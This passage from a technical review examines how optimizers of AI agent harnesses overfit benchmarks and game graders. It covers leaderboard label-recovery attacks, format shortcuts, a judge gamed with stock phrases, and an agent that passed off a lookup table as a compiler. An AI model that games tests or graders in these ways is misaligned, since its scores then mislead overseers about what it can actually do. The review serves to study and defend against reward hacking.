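where σ is the standard deviation of a single harness's score. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derive this from a more general limit, σ√(2I), where I measures how much the choice depends on the noise in the scores. When somebody picks the best of k equal candidates, I is at most ln k.

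Take 89 tasks, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a true pass rate of 70%, and 60 candidates, about as many as a typical Meta-Harness search produces:

```
σ              = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 89)  = 0.049
σ × √(2 ln 60) = 0.049 × 2.86       = 0.14
```

The winner could therefore score up to 84% on average, 14 points above the 70% of new tasks it would pass. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the average excess is about 11 points and approaches the 14-point limit as the number of candidates grows. Choosing at random among the six best candidates instead of taking the winner lowers the limit only to about 10 points.

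The value of σ assumes that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, and the excess comes near the limit only if the candidates' errors are also independent of each other. In a real search, most candidates are edits of earlier ones and fail many of the same tasks, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. Real differences in quality also reduce the bias, because a harness that is far better than the others will win despite the noise.

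Rerunning the winning harness on the same 89 tasks removes only part of the excess in its score. More runs average out the luck of any single run, but a harness that happens to suit these tasks will still suit them when rerun.

### Recovering answers from scores

Selection bias grows slowly. Going from 60 candidates to 3,600 raises the limit only from 14 points to 20. An optimizer can do much better by using the scores to build new candidates, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed with an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Competitors in such a contest submit a list of predicted labels for the test cases, and the organizer publishes the share that is right. For labels of 0 or 1, the attacker needs no model at all:

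1. Submit k random lists of labels.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
3. For each test case, take the label that most of the kept lists contain.

Here is a small example in which the hidden labels are 1 0 1 1 0 0.

| Submission | Labels | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First random list | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Second random list | 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 4 of 6 | Yes |
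| Third random list | 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Fourth random list | 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 2 of 6 | No |
| Majority of the kept lists | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 6 of 6 | |

The errors in this example happen to fall in different places. In a large contest, each kept list is only slightly better than chance, but the majority vote adds up these advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test cases, the attacker's lead over chance grows at least in proportion to √(k/n).

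The simulated attack used a leaderboard with 4,000 labels. By a rough calculation, combining 1,000 random submissions would produce a list that matches 61% of those labels, while the best single submission would match at most 53%. On any other labels, the combined list is still right only half the time.

An agent's optimizer doesn't normally submit lists of labels, but it can gain similar control if its program recognizes individual test cases and treats them differently. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves that such a program can raise its measured score in proportion to √(k/n), where k is now the number of comparisons, with no change in true performance. This holds even if the optimizer learns only which of two candidates did better. Gallego also found that language models optimizing GPU programs wrote code of this kind without being told to game the test. The method depends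 on guessing which cases will appear, so a program gains almost nothing from it if the cases come from a range so large that no single case is likely.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. The organizer chooses a step size η and keeps the lowest published error rate, R. A submission with error rate L gets one of two replies:

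- If L is less than R − η, the organizer rounds L to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new R.
- Otherwise, the organizer publishes the old R again.

Most random lists now get the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones scored slightly better than chance. Each new record also makes it less likely that another list will beat it.

With a suitable step η, the published best R is very likely to be within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, however the competitor chooses the k submissions. Because R can fall only about 1/η times, there are relatively few sequences of replies that a competitor could see. Each sequence determines what the competitor submits next, so Blum and Hardt can list every possible submission before looking at the data and apply an ordinary statistical bound to the whole list. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error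 below the order of √(log k / n).

The Ladder estimates the quality of only the best submission so far. That was enough in practice for one real contest on Kaggle, a competition website. Blum and Hardt reprocessed 1,785 submissions with a version that sets its step size automatically, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the simulated attack. The protection weakens if a competitor uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

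The reusable holdout protects a held-out set that an analyst wants to consult many times. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call their algorithm Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training set freely but has to ask Thresholdout about the held-out set. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new model, the algorithm computes the answer on both sets and compares them:

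1. If the two answers differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training answer.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
3. Once the budget has run out, it stops answering.

When an analyst's improvements carry over, the analyst learns little beyond that fact. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits any single record's influence on the output.

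Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, all answers to m questions are within τ of the truth as long as the analyst has overfitted fewer than B times. The required number of held-out cases is of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

Asking more questions raises the requirement only slightly, because m appears only inside logarithms. Overfitting more often raises it much faster, roughly with the square root of B.

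These guarantees are of little use for small agent benchmarks. With the theorem's constants, answering 60 questions to within ten points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one, would require about 1.3 million held-out cases. The algorithm may work well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a better guarantee for a simpler version of the Ladder, which tells the optimizer only whether each candidate beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation cases and at most 50 candidates, the score at the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of the true score at 95% confidence. With 89 tasks and 60 candidates, the same formula gives a margin of 36 points. Another defence, from *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023), limits the bias by computing each answer from a small random subset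 of the data.

### Counting the information in feedback

All these defences restrict what the optimizer can learn about the particular test cases. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, turn this into a general bound. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the score on n independently drawn tasks and the score on new tasks of the same kind is at most

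√(I / 2n)

Here I is the mutual information between the tasks and the final harness, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). It measures how much someone who saw only the harness could infer about which tasks were in the set. If the optimizer can access the tasks only through feedback, the harness can't contain more information about them than the feedback did. Information from successive rounds adds up.

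A score out of 89 has 90 possible values, from 0 to 89, so it carries at most log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. Sixty scores carry up to 390 bits, or 270 nats:

√(270 / (2 × 89)) = 1.23

Two scores between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so the bound excludes nothing. Less detailed feedback gives lower limits.

| What the optimizer learns from the 89 tasks | Information, at most | Limit on the expected gap |
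|---|---|---|
| Which of 60 candidates, all written beforehand, scored best | 4.1 nats | 15 points |
| Whether each of 60 candidates beat the best so far | 42 nats | 48 points |
| The score of each of 60 candidates | 270 nats | None |

The first row repeats the selection problem. Its limit is 15 points instead of 14 because this bound holds for any pass rate, including 50%, where scores vary most.

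A bound above 1 doesn't mean that severe overfitting will happen, but a simple attack shows that it is possible in principle from scores alone. Suppose all 89 tasks had yes-or-no answers and the grader was consistent. An optimizer could submit one list of answers, then change a different answer each time and see whether the score rose or fell. After 60 scores it would know 59 answers. By guessing the other 30, it would score about 83% on average without any ability to do the tasks.

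*VERSE* (2026) applies the same counting argument to an optimizer of agent harnesses. The optimizer never runs the validation tasks, but it receives their scores and summaries of the outcomes. The bound depends on how many different replies the optimizer could have received about those tasks, not on the length or content of the harness it writes or the amount of training data it reads. An optimizer can therefore read every trace from the search set without making a separate validation score less reliable, as long as it gets little feedback from the validation tasks.

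### What a trace adds

Agent tasks rarely have yes-or-no answers, so their answers are harder to recover from scores. Suppose a task's answer is a four-digit code. With only right-or-wrong feedback, an optimizer trying codes in random order needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If the feedback names the first wrong digit, 40 attempts are always enough. If the trace includes the grader's expected answer, the optimizer can copy the code after reading one trace.

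Research on learning from written feedback describes the same saving as an advantage. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) defines a measure, the transfer eluder dimension, that is small when one piece of feedback removes much of the uncertainty about how the reward works. Learning can then be faster than from scores. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses this theory to argue that written critiques can reduce the number of attempts exponentially on reasoning tasks, as the digit-by-digit feedback does for the code. These results concern how quickly a learner can discover what earns a reward. If the reward is a benchmark score, detailed feedback can also help the learner find stored answers and faults in the grader faster.

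Gallego calculates how many more test configurations an evaluator needs when the optimizer receives richer feedback. Suppose a search runs for ten rounds and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the score doesn't overstate true performance by more than a tenth of the score's range. If the optimizer learns only whether each candidate won, the evaluator needs about 530 test configurations. Gallego's optimizers also received the speed measured on each of three configurations. Counting each speed as a 64-bit number raises the requirement to about 67,000. This is a worst-case count, since most of the digits in a speed measurement are useless to an optimizer. A full trace can contain far more text, but much of it is equally useless for finding answers.

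It also matters how the information is spread over the tasks. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) reviews a tighter bound that treats each task separately. For scores between 0 and 1 it becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ √(Iᵢ / 2)

where Iᵢ is the information the harness contains about task i. A random four-digit code carries 9.2 nats. If a trace reveals the code for one of 89 tasks and nothing about the others, the bound on total information allows a gap of 23 points, while the task-by-task bound allows 2.4. The real maximum is one task, or 1.1 points. A single leaked answer therefore does little damage, but an optimizer that reads a trace from every task may collect an answer from each.

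### What the theory leaves out

The bounds cover every possible optimizer, including one that submits random answers and combines the lucky ones. Real optimizers make some edits more often than others. A language model that has learned how people write programs is more likely to try a better search query or a longer time limit than to write a table of arbitrary labels.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether this preference could explain why repeated use of benchmarks has caused less overfitting than the theory allows. A Claude agent developed machine-learning models on eight datasets. It could see its models' scores on the validation data, but not the data itself. Another model then condensed each successful strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens, too few to hold much information about thousands of individual validation cases. A fresh agent received this note and the training data, but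 neither the validation data nor the first agent's code. Its models matched or beat the originals, within a 5% tolerance, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, the bound for a 32-token note is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely.

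The same agents did overfit when they could inspect individual validation cases and were told to maximize the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Inspecting cases is more like reading traces than seeing a score is. But the instructions had also changed, and some of the validation sets were smaller or had deliberately wrong labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the overfitting came from access alone. The ordinary experiments also had at least 5,000 validation cases per dataset, which leaves much less random variation to exploit than 89 tasks do.

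Measuring how much information a trace contains doesn't distinguish useful lessons from stored answers either. In the date-parser example, the general advice about leap years and the stored answer for one date came from the same trace. A large amount of information in a trace is therefore a reason to test the result on new tasks, but it doesn't by itself show that the gain is false.

Testing on new tasks doesn't catch every way an optimizer can game the score. In this theory, the true score is the average over all tasks of the same kind, as marked by the same grader. If the grader accepts bad work that follows a certain format, an optimizer can learn to use that format, and the higher score will carry over to held-out tasks, so statistically this isn't overfitting. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same distinction: new inputs can expose memorized cases,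 but if the same biased judge marks them, they can miss a shortcut that works throughout the benchmark.

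## Overfitting to a benchmark's tasks and format

Lee and colleagues tested their text classification and mathematics harnesses on new tasks, but scored their Terminal-Bench harness on the same 89 tasks that the optimizer had learned from.

Lee and colleagues call this a "discovery problem", where the aim is to find a harness that does well on one hard, contested benchmark. They note that other teams openly revise their harnesses against Terminal-Bench in the same way. The benchmark is also small and expensive to run, so holding out tasks would have left the optimizer much less to learn from. They inspected the harnesses by hand for overfitting and ran pattern searches for text copied from particular tasks. They accept that the result is specialized to Terminal-Bench.

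These checks find stored answers well, because a line of code that names a task is easy to spot. They can't detect a harness that won by luck, or one whose general-looking rules happen to suit these 89 tasks. Luck matters here because the final lead was small. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness passed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% on the public leaderboard for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it led the next-best agent by 2.1 points, or about two tasks. Picking the best of 60 equally good candidates could produce a larger lead by chance. The winning edit, a list of the installed tools and files, could plausibly help with other command-line work, but a score on the search tasks can't confirm that.

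### Repeated attempts and a split benchmark

An optimizer tries its search tasks many times, and some of its gain may come from the repetition alone. In July 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared harness evolution with simpler ways of spending the same budget. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has repaired versions of the faulty tasks, and allowed five attempts per task:

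- In parallel sampling, the agent makes five separate attempts.
- In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one.
- In harness evolution, an optimizer revises one harness for all the tasks after each round.
- In harness scaling, it revises a separate harness for each task.

The table gives averages over three models. In the first column, the methods had no test results to learn from or to use in choosing between attempts. In the second column, they had those results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

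| Method | Without test results | With test results, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution came last in both columns. Without test results, it did slightly worse than a single attempt with the initial harness, which passed 68.2%.

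This comparison leaves out the main advantage of a better harness, which is that it can be reused on any number of tasks after a single search, while repeated sampling takes extra compute on every new task. Wang and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses, and 34 for the final test. On those 34 tasks, the average pass rate was 63.2% with both the initial and the evolved harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points.

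They read this as a sign of severe overfitting, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Even when they searched and scored on all 89 tasks, a single attempt with the evolved harness scored only 2.1 points higher than one with the initial harness, so the gain was small to begin with. Each task in a test set of 34 is worth 2.9 points, so a real improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

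Also, the experiment used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the optimizer of Lin and colleagues, rather than Meta-Harness. AHE ran without the component that searches outside sources for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark, which would have made it hard to tell what the optimizer had learned from feedback. The optimizer ran for five rounds, compared with about 20 in a typical Meta-Harness run.

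Revising the harness did help on long games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games whose rules an agent must work out by playing, and it scores the agent's efficiency against a person's. When the agent could revise its whole harness during play, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote their own tools, including one that compares successive screens. The gains were smaller on five simulation and strategy games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, at 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4. In all of these games, the agent adapted its harness to the same game it was scored on, so the results show that revising a harness can help with one difficult task, but not whether the revised harness would help with others.

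### Optimizers that did better on new tasks

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test set. It gave the optimizer 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, kept the other 450 for the final test, and used GPT-5.4 in every role.

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE, after 20 rounds | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, after 5 rounds | 66.0% | 60.4% |

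About a third of AHE's gain carried over to the held-out tasks, compared with nearly three quarters of HarnessCompass's. HarnessCompass forbids its optimizer to mention particular tasks, tests or private functions. Each rule must state when it applies, in terms an agent can judge on a task it has never seen. Adding only this restriction to the basic loop brought the held-out score to 58.4%. The finished harness also raised the held-out score of a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 70.2% to 73.6%. These results come from HarnessCompass's developers, but with 450 test tasks, the 8.8-point gain is too large to explain by luck on a few of them.

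In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) studied the effect of optimizing an agent a second time. The first round used 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the second added 10 more. Between the rounds, they tested each optimized agent on all 22 tasks, with two attempts per task. They work for RELAI, whose own optimizer, RELAI-VCL, came first at every stage they reported.

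However, the score between the rounds mixes the 12 tasks the optimizers had already used with 10 new ones. Excluding the old tasks changes the ranking. On the new tasks, the Meta-Harness agent succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, RELAI-VCL's in 13, the original agent in 10, and the agent from GEPA, a prompt optimizer, in 7. GEPA had expanded a five-line prompt to 103 lines, with lessons organized around individual search tasks. Meta-Harness had made the harness better at recognizing when a command had finished and at handling malformed tool calls. It makes sense that Meta-Harness's changes would carry over better to new tasks, although 20 attempts per agent on 10 tasks are weak evidence for the exact ranking.

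In the second round, the optimizers could learn from all 22 tasks. GEPA's agent rose from 54.5% to 72.7%, and RELAI-VCL's from 72.7% to 77.3%. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. Meta-Harness fell from 68.2% to 59.1%, so an optimizer that does well on new tasks after one round doesn't necessarily keep improving. Because no tasks were held out in this round, these scores don't measure how the final agents would do on new ones.

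### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

Held-out tasks expose only some shortcuts. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A task-specific shortcut depends on recognizing a particular task, as when a harness spots one question and opens the document known to contain its answer, so it doesn't help with new questions. A benchmark-wide shortcut depends on a pattern that is present throughout the benchmark but isn't required by the work itself. It also raises the score on held-out tasks, because they come in the same format.

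Their main example is OfficeQA, whose 246 questions concern 697 issues of the US *Treasury Bulletin*. About 58% of the questions mention a scale such as thousands or millions, so the agent often has to find the unit of a figure. In the text version of the documents, 95% of the lines that state a unit are directly above a table. An optimizer could therefore write an instruction to take the unit from the line above the table. This would usually work on held-out questions but fail if a new release of the same documents put the units somewhere else. An instruction to keep track of the unit of every number would work in both releases.

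Whether the first rule is a fault depends on how people will use the agent. If the agent will only ever read bulletins in this layout, the rule is useful knowledge about the documents. Zhu and colleagues leave this question to the benchmark's specification, which has to state what users can rely on and what may change.

The rule about units is hypothetical, but *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real shortcut in LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times. Meta-Harness and two other optimizers found this pattern and built it into their harnesses. With a very small model, the harness from Meta-Harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained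 such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall held-out score was about 60%, compared with 31% on the questions where the shortcut didn't apply.

Ding and colleagues then estimated how much such shortcuts contribute. They examined 25 combinations of optimizer, model and benchmark, 21 of which showed a clear gain on the search set. For each, an AI agent looked for shortcuts in the new harness and disabled them, and a person checked its proposals. They also gave the original harness as much computation as the new one used. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remainder is only an upper limit on real improvement. In two cases on SWE-bench Verified, they attributed none of the gain to shortcuts or extra computation, yet the new harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

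Choosing a harness by its score on separate validation tasks didn't solve the overfitting problem. It improved the final test score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in the other six. Shortcuts that work across the whole benchmark also raise scores on a validation set with the same format.

### Splitting a gain in two

To measure how much a gain depends on the format, Zhu and colleagues run the same tasks in the original format and in a version without the shortcut. They compare the new harness with the initial one both times:

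G_original = G_neutral + Δ

G_original is the new harness's gain over the initial harness in the original format, and G_neutral is its gain once the shortcut is gone. Δ is the part of the original gain that depended on the shortcut. Using gains instead of raw scores allows for the possibility that the new format is harder for every harness.

They tested this on Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks with shortcuts they had planted themselves. An existing optimizer, HarnessEvolve, gained 11.7 points over the initial harness in the original format and 3.0 points without the shortcuts:

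```
11.7 = 3.0 + 8.7
```

About three quarters of the gain therefore depended on the shortcuts. A held-out set in the original format couldn't have shown this, because its tasks would have contained the shortcuts too.

### Finding a format that breaks the gain

In a real benchmark, nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts to remove. Zhu and colleagues propose a procedure called CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution) to look for them during optimization. One coding agent, the Proposer, improves the harness. Another, the Challenger, looks for changes of format that make the improvement disappear. In the OfficeQA experiment, a round worked as follows:

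1. The Proposer reads the earlier harnesses, scores and traces and writes three new candidates. The current and initial harnesses also stay in the running. CHASE picks the one with the highest score among those that lose no more than 5 points of their gain under any format change already in its archive.
2. The Challenger studies the chosen harness and its traces on a second set of tasks, then proposes eight changes of format.
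3. A program checks that each change keeps the questions, answers, document contents, tools, limits and scoring the same. It also rejects rules that depend on particular questions.
4. CHASE tries up to two of the remaining changes on the second set of tasks and keeps the one that removes more of the gain.
5. It tests that change again on fresh tasks. If the gain falls by at least 7.5 points, the change goes into the archive and limits what the Proposer can do in later rounds.

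After three rounds, CHASE chooses the best of the harnesses that meet the 5-point limit for every archived change. The researchers then test it once on tasks that neither agent has seen.

The first new harness for OfficeQA gave 8 more correct answers than the initial one in 98 attempts at the search questions. The Challenger's hypothesis was that the new harness relied on where the documents put units and notes, and it proposed gathering these above each table. The code that ran instead moved the text of each search result into a field with a different name, without changing the order of the text. With this change, the new harness gave 5 fewer correct answers than the initial one. On 24 fresh questions, the new harness's gain over the initial one fell by 14 points.

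Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the harness had come to depend on units and notes being in their usual places. But when they also moved the units and notes, its average score didn't change any further. The experiment shows that the gain was fragile but doesn't establish why.

The 5-point limit can also lead CHASE to reject one candidate and then accept another that gained less in both formats. In the second round, one candidate gained 15.3 points on the search questions in the original format and 9.2 in the changed one. CHASE rejected it because the second gain was 6.1 points smaller. In the third round, CHASE accepted a candidate that gained 4.1 points in the original format and nothing in the changed one. Ranking candidates by the smaller of their two gains would have put the rejected one first. On the 76 final test questions, the accepted candidate scored 0.9 points above the initial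 harness in the original format and 3.5 points above it in the changed format. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence for CHASE is stronger on Syn-Ledger, where the final test had 208 tasks. CHASE gained less than HarnessEvolve in the original format (5.3 points vs. 11.7) but much more without the planted shortcuts (23.1 vs. 3.0). CHASE is meant to produce this result, but Syn-Ledger was designed to contain shortcuts.

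### Twenty-one programming tasks

Zhu and colleagues also tried CHASE on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The archived change altered the formatting of the problem descriptions and the order of the fields in tool output. The final test had 21 tasks with five attempts each, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Harness | Original format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
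| Initial harness | 59 of 105 | 60 of 105 |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 of 105 | 64 of 105 |
| CHASE | 71 of 105 | 71 of 105 |

HarnessEvolve's gain over the initial harness fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE's fell only from 11.43 to 10.48. CHASE solved the same number of tasks in both formats, and its gain shrank because the initial harness solved one more in the second.

HarnessEvolve's whole loss is five attempts, which is the number made at each task. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so five of them provide much less information than five different tasks would. The 95% intervals for the scores in the original format overlap almost completely (49% to 80% for HarnessEvolve and 53% to 81% for CHASE). CHASE probably did improve on the initial harness, since the interval for that gain is 1.9 to 22.9 points, but these tasks aren't enough to establish that it withstands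 a change of format better than HarnessEvolve.

The comparison also favours CHASE because its search had already accounted for this change, while the change was new to HarnessEvolve. A fairer test uses a change that is new to both. Zhu and colleagues tried one on OfficeQA by reversing the order of the data columns in tables, but they compared only CHASE's harness with the initial one. Both scored 67.1%. CHASE's harness stayed within the 5-point limit only because its gain had been just 0.9 points to begin with.

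### The missing experiment on traces

None of these studies varied only the optimizer's access to traces and then measured performance both on held-out tasks and in a changed format. Lee and colleagues varied what the optimizer could read, but reported the comparison only for the search set. In the experiments on new tasks and formats, the researchers compared whole optimizers, which differ in much more than access to traces.

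While developing HarnessCompass, the researchers supplemented the optimizer's trace evidence with the agent's own reports on what had made the harness hard to use. The score on the search tasks rose from 62.0% to 66.0%, while the held-out score fell from 58.4% to 55.8%. The richer feedback may have encouraged overfitting, but the number of rounds also grew from 2 to 12, which could have had the same effect. A later step merged separate sets of edits and removed doubtful ones, raising the held-out score to 60.4% with the extra reports still in use.

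A direct test would give the same optimizer only scores in one condition and full traces in the other, with the same starting harness and number of candidates in both. If traces mainly help it learn particular tasks, the advantage from traces should shrink on held-out tasks. If they mainly help it find benchmark-wide shortcuts, the advantage should remain on held-out tasks but shrink when the format changes. An advantage that remains after both changes would be good evidence that the optimizer learned something useful from the traces.

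Such a test would need far more than 21 or 34 tasks. At a pass rate of around 60% and the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,500 tasks per harness to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two harnesses whose results are independent. Running both harnesses on the same tasks reduces that number, but each condition would also need several searches, because the same optimizer can find a good harness in one run and a poor one in the next.

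## Gaming the grader and altering its records

An optimizer can raise a score by exploiting mistakes in the grader. Testing on new tasks won't reveal this if the same grader scores them. Agents that edit their own harness can also change how their scores are computed or recorded, because the harness often contains the code that does both.

### How selection finds a grader's mistakes

Some mistakes are harmless. If a grader gives every answer ten points too many, the best answer still comes first. The damage comes from mistakes that favour some answers over others, even if those answers are rare. Wahi illustrates this with an imaginary model that can give five answers:

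| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The grader is nearly right about A, B and C, so a person who checked it on 100 typical answers would find about four serious errors. Now suppose an optimizer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

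| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A little selection helps, because it replaces A and B with C. With enough draws, the optimizer nearly always ends up with E. This can happen without any information about the grader's error on E, and the scores don't reveal the problem because they rise the whole time.

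### Three cases from production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimizers in production, mostly for agents that review contracts and other legal documents.

In the compliance tests, an agent had to decide whether a clause broke the rules, quote the offending text and explain the problem. A model judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. The optimizer then made the agent open every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

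The original 23.1% may have been too low. In another case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a clause about revenue targets didn't belong in a contract but gave different reasons, and the judge failed the agent for leaving out an expected phrase. So some of the newly accepted explanations may have been right all along. The judge's score was an unreliable measure of the agent's reasoning both before and after the change.

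A separate optimizer tuned a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to people's. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, and the program that read them silently filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the optimization loop promoted the broken prompt.

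A judge that scores too generously can have a larger average error than one that gives every program a 3. Suppose people rate four programs 1, 3, 3 and 4, and the generous judge gives them 3, 4, 3 and 5. Its scores are off by 1 point on average. Giving every program a 3 is off by only 0.75 on average, even though it doesn't separate the best program from the worst.

The third case began with a wrong label. A program converted reviewers' feedback into expected answers by looking for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment called it a violation. A contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore received a "compliant" label. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a false alarm, so the optimizer deleted the agent's tax rules.

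The trace of such a run appears to show an ordinary agent error to an optimizer that reads it. The reviewer's comment contained evidence of the real error, but the labelling program had ignored it. Held-out cases labelled by the same program would not have helped, because the agent without tax rules would have scored higher on those too.

### Attempts to repair the judge

The code judge's mistakes were consistently in the code's favor. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that leaked memory until it crashed, while an expert gave it 1. It also praised some code as "defensive" when that code silently discarded every error. An optimizer can exploit consistent errors much more easily than random ones.

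Wahi rewrote the judge's instructions over four rounds without improving its ratings. The judge exactly matched the reference rating for 25 of 54 code directories at the start, and for between 23 and 25 after these rounds. For the fifth change, Wahi had the judge write its explanation before its rating instead of after, and the number of matches rose to 28. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than telling it what to value. That may be right, but the evidence is a gain of three directories over the original prompt, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

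Other parts of Wahi's account have similar limits. It has one author, and the systems are internal, so nobody else can rerun the tests. The ten test suites had 9 to 100 cases each, mostly fewer than 20, and each pass rate comes from a single run. All the models belong to one family. Wahi also says in one place that only a human audit caught the placeholder incident, but elsewhere lists it among the rejections by automatic checks. The account is still good evidence that these failures can happen, but not of how common they are.

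*PrefPO* (2026) tested prompt optimizers on difficult instruction-following prompts and had a model look for "prompt hacking", such as adding constraints that the grading criteria don't require. The model flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an existing optimizer, and 37% of those from the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one that only asked for a response in English. Some of the flagged prompts are therefore probably harmless, but TextGrad's rate is far too high to be explained by false positives alone.

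A second judge offers limited protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied judges that grade without a reference answer. Models trained against such a judge learned to produce errors that it accepted, and judges from other model families also accepted these errors.

### What happens as the search continues

Zhao and colleagues used SpecBench to test whether early gaming disappears as an agent keeps improving its program, as it would if the gaming were just a sign of unfinished work. They paired coding agents with search programs that choose which version of the code to develop next.

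The typical gap between the visible and held-out pass rates stayed above zero throughout the search. With two agents, Codex and Claude Code, it started small and grew in later steps. The worst gaps also persisted and often widened. The increase was clearest when the search program branched from the best version so far or always refined the latest one. It was smaller when the program refined a single line of versions and kept the best.

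The 2,900-line lookup table that one agent passed off as a compiler came from a search of this kind. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

The search program chose the lookup table because it compared only the visible scores. Anyone who read the saved versions could have gone back to the real compiler.

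Improving the visible tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined several features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows a clearer trend. Agents tried to speed up small GPU programs in 43 tasks. The visible score was the speed of the program by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a faster program was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100 steps. Like SpecBench, the study counts every such gap as reward hacking, but a real speedup in the program can leave training no faster if something else limits training speed.

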